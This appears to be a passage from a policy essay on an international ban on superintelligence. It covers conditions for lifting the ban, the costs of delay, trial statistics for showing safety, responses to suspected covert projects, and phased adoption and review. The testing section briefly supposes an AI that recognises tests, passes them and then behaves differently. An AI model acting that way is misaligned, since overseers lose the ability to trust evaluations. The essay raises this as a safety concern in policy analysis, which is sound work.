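The size of the jump depends on what the ban restricts. If the number of chips stayed fixed and algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, developers would have about 14 times as much effective computing power after ten years. Governments that ended the ban on purpose could avoid a jump by raising the ceiling gradually. If they tripled it each year, releasing the whole gain would take almost two and a half years. If the ban collapsed, nobody would manage a gradual release, so a ban that might collapse should restrict both chips and research.

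The opposite worry is that a pause would never end. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is little pressure to lift those bans. Supporters of Plan S cite cloning as evidence that a long halt can work, but it also shows that temporary caution can become permanent. Once a ban has laws, an agency and inspectors to enforce it, some people will have an interest in keeping it.

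MIRI does not want a permanent ban. As one supporter of the halt points out, MIRI thinks never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, because humanity would lose so much. The AI Futures Project doubts that a permanent ban is possible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it. Others would be happy for the ban to last forever, including a commenter on Plan A who called handing control to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent".

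A long delay could do great harm even if it eventually ended. About 60 million people die each year. If an aligned superintelligence could immediately prevent all those deaths, a 30-year delay would lead to about 1.8 billion deaths, equal to 22 percent of the people now alive. On that extreme assumption, somebody who cared only about the present generation should support the delay only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 22 percentage points. Somebody who also cared about future generations could accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. On either view, the delay should be extended by another year only if that year would reduce the risk enough to outweigh the harm it would do.

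### Conditions for lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest that the conditions might include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously

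They add that governments may also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first.

A record of success on weaker systems is useful but can't prove that a superintelligence would be safe. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by Huamani and Chan, suggests that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by how long it has gone without a crash. Airlines became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but a disaster with an unaligned superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

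Showing that failures are rare also takes many trials. If a system behaves well in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. They would need around 3,000 trials to show a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence. The trials would have to resemble real use, and an AI that could tell when people were testing it might pass all of them and then behave differently. Researchers would therefore need to understand why a method works, as well as how often it has worked.

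Under the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council would decide when to end the ban, and either the US or China could keep it in place. One of Plan A's authors objects that the agreement has no good exit plan and would slow practical safety research. A supporter replies that people who have seen decades of further research should decide, since anything more specific now would be guesswork. Leaving the technical test to them is reasonable, but negotiators could settle in advance who will assess the evidence and what happens if the assessors disagree.

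A panel of scientists chosen by several countries could, for example, publish its findings before the Council votes. Nobody who would profit from lifting the ban should sit on the panel. If the long project were human enhancement, the enhanced researchers who found a solution might be the best judges of it. Other experts could still check the researchers' understanding by asking them to predict the results of experiments on small models before anyone ran them.

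The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol forbids mining, and members cannot lift that ban unless binding rules for mining are already in force. An AI treaty could likewise require the monitored development project to exist before the ban ends, so that companies don't start racing again.

### When waiting becomes the bigger risk

The long project may go slowly, or never succeed. Let P be the chance of disaster if governments build superintelligence now, and U the chance if the ban collapses into a race. Another year of research lowers P by r, but the ban has a chance h of collapsing during that year. Waiting a year therefore gives a chance of disaster of

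hU + (1 − h)(P − r)

This is lower than P when r is greater than h(U − P)/(1 − h). If P is 30 percent, U is 80 percent and h is 2 percent, governments should wait as long as research lowers the risk by more than about one percentage point a year. If h is 9 percent, research has to lower the risk by almost five points a year.

The rule accounts for only the next year. If research stalled and r fell to zero, following the rule would mean building at once, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. Few people would accept that if a breakthrough or a different project might still reduce the risk. One of Plan A's authors says the plan could fall back on human enhancement if its approach to alignment failed. Governments would do better to start several projects at the beginning. Otherwise they might spend 20 years on alignment research, give up, and then wait another 20 for enhanced children to grow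 up.

Suspicion of a covert project would make waiting look more dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Abandoning the agreement could easily be a mistake. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating. It then receives evidence that would turn up in 90 percent of cases where a rival is cheating, but also in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. The chance of cheating rises to only 32 percent, so the rival is still probably complying.

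A government that responded to a suspected rival project by racing would create at least one dangerous project where there might have been none. Its superintelligence would be no safer than the rival's unless the government had better alignment methods. The government should first demand an inspection and be ready to attack the suspected site. Racing could make sense only if those steps failed and the government had good reason to think its own system would be aligned. In that case, both countries would probably be better off sharing their alignment methods.

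### Entering by stages and reviewing the rules

Governments can adopt the ban in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then adding stricter ones as political support grows. Arms control has often developed this way. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) notes that most past arrangements were binding treaties between two countries, but some were political declarations or promises by a single government. Such promises are easier to make than treaties, though they are also easier to abandon.

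The US has hardly begun to make AI safeguards mandatory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that the September accord does not compel AI companies to adopt its safeguards. Work on nuclear risk may be a better starting point for the US and China. Perry World House reports that concern about military AI has already led to modest progress outside formal arms control, and it has started a project to find further measures that both governments might accept.

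The ban could be phased in, starting with incident reports and declarations of chips, continuing with tracking from the factory and inspections, and ending with limits on training and research. But each stage could take too long, since the AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If the phase-in took five years and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about 240-fold before the final limits took effect. Early announcements would also give governments time to hide chips. So it makes sense to count chips first and to set dates for the later stages instead of waiting for everyone to feel ready.

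Governments will need to review the ban regularly. They will have to lower the computing limits as algorithms improve, check whether inspections still work, and assess the long project's progress. They should not have to vote to keep the ban at each review. If a 30-year ban expired every five years and each renewal had a 95 percent chance of passing, the chance of all five renewals passing would be only 77 percent.

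The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is reviewed about every five years but no longer needs to be renewed. It began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had, but the treaty remained in force. The limits in an AI ban could likewise stay in place unless governments agree to change them. To keep the ban from continuing out of habit, each review could publish new estimates of P, U, h and r, along with the reasons for waiting longer.
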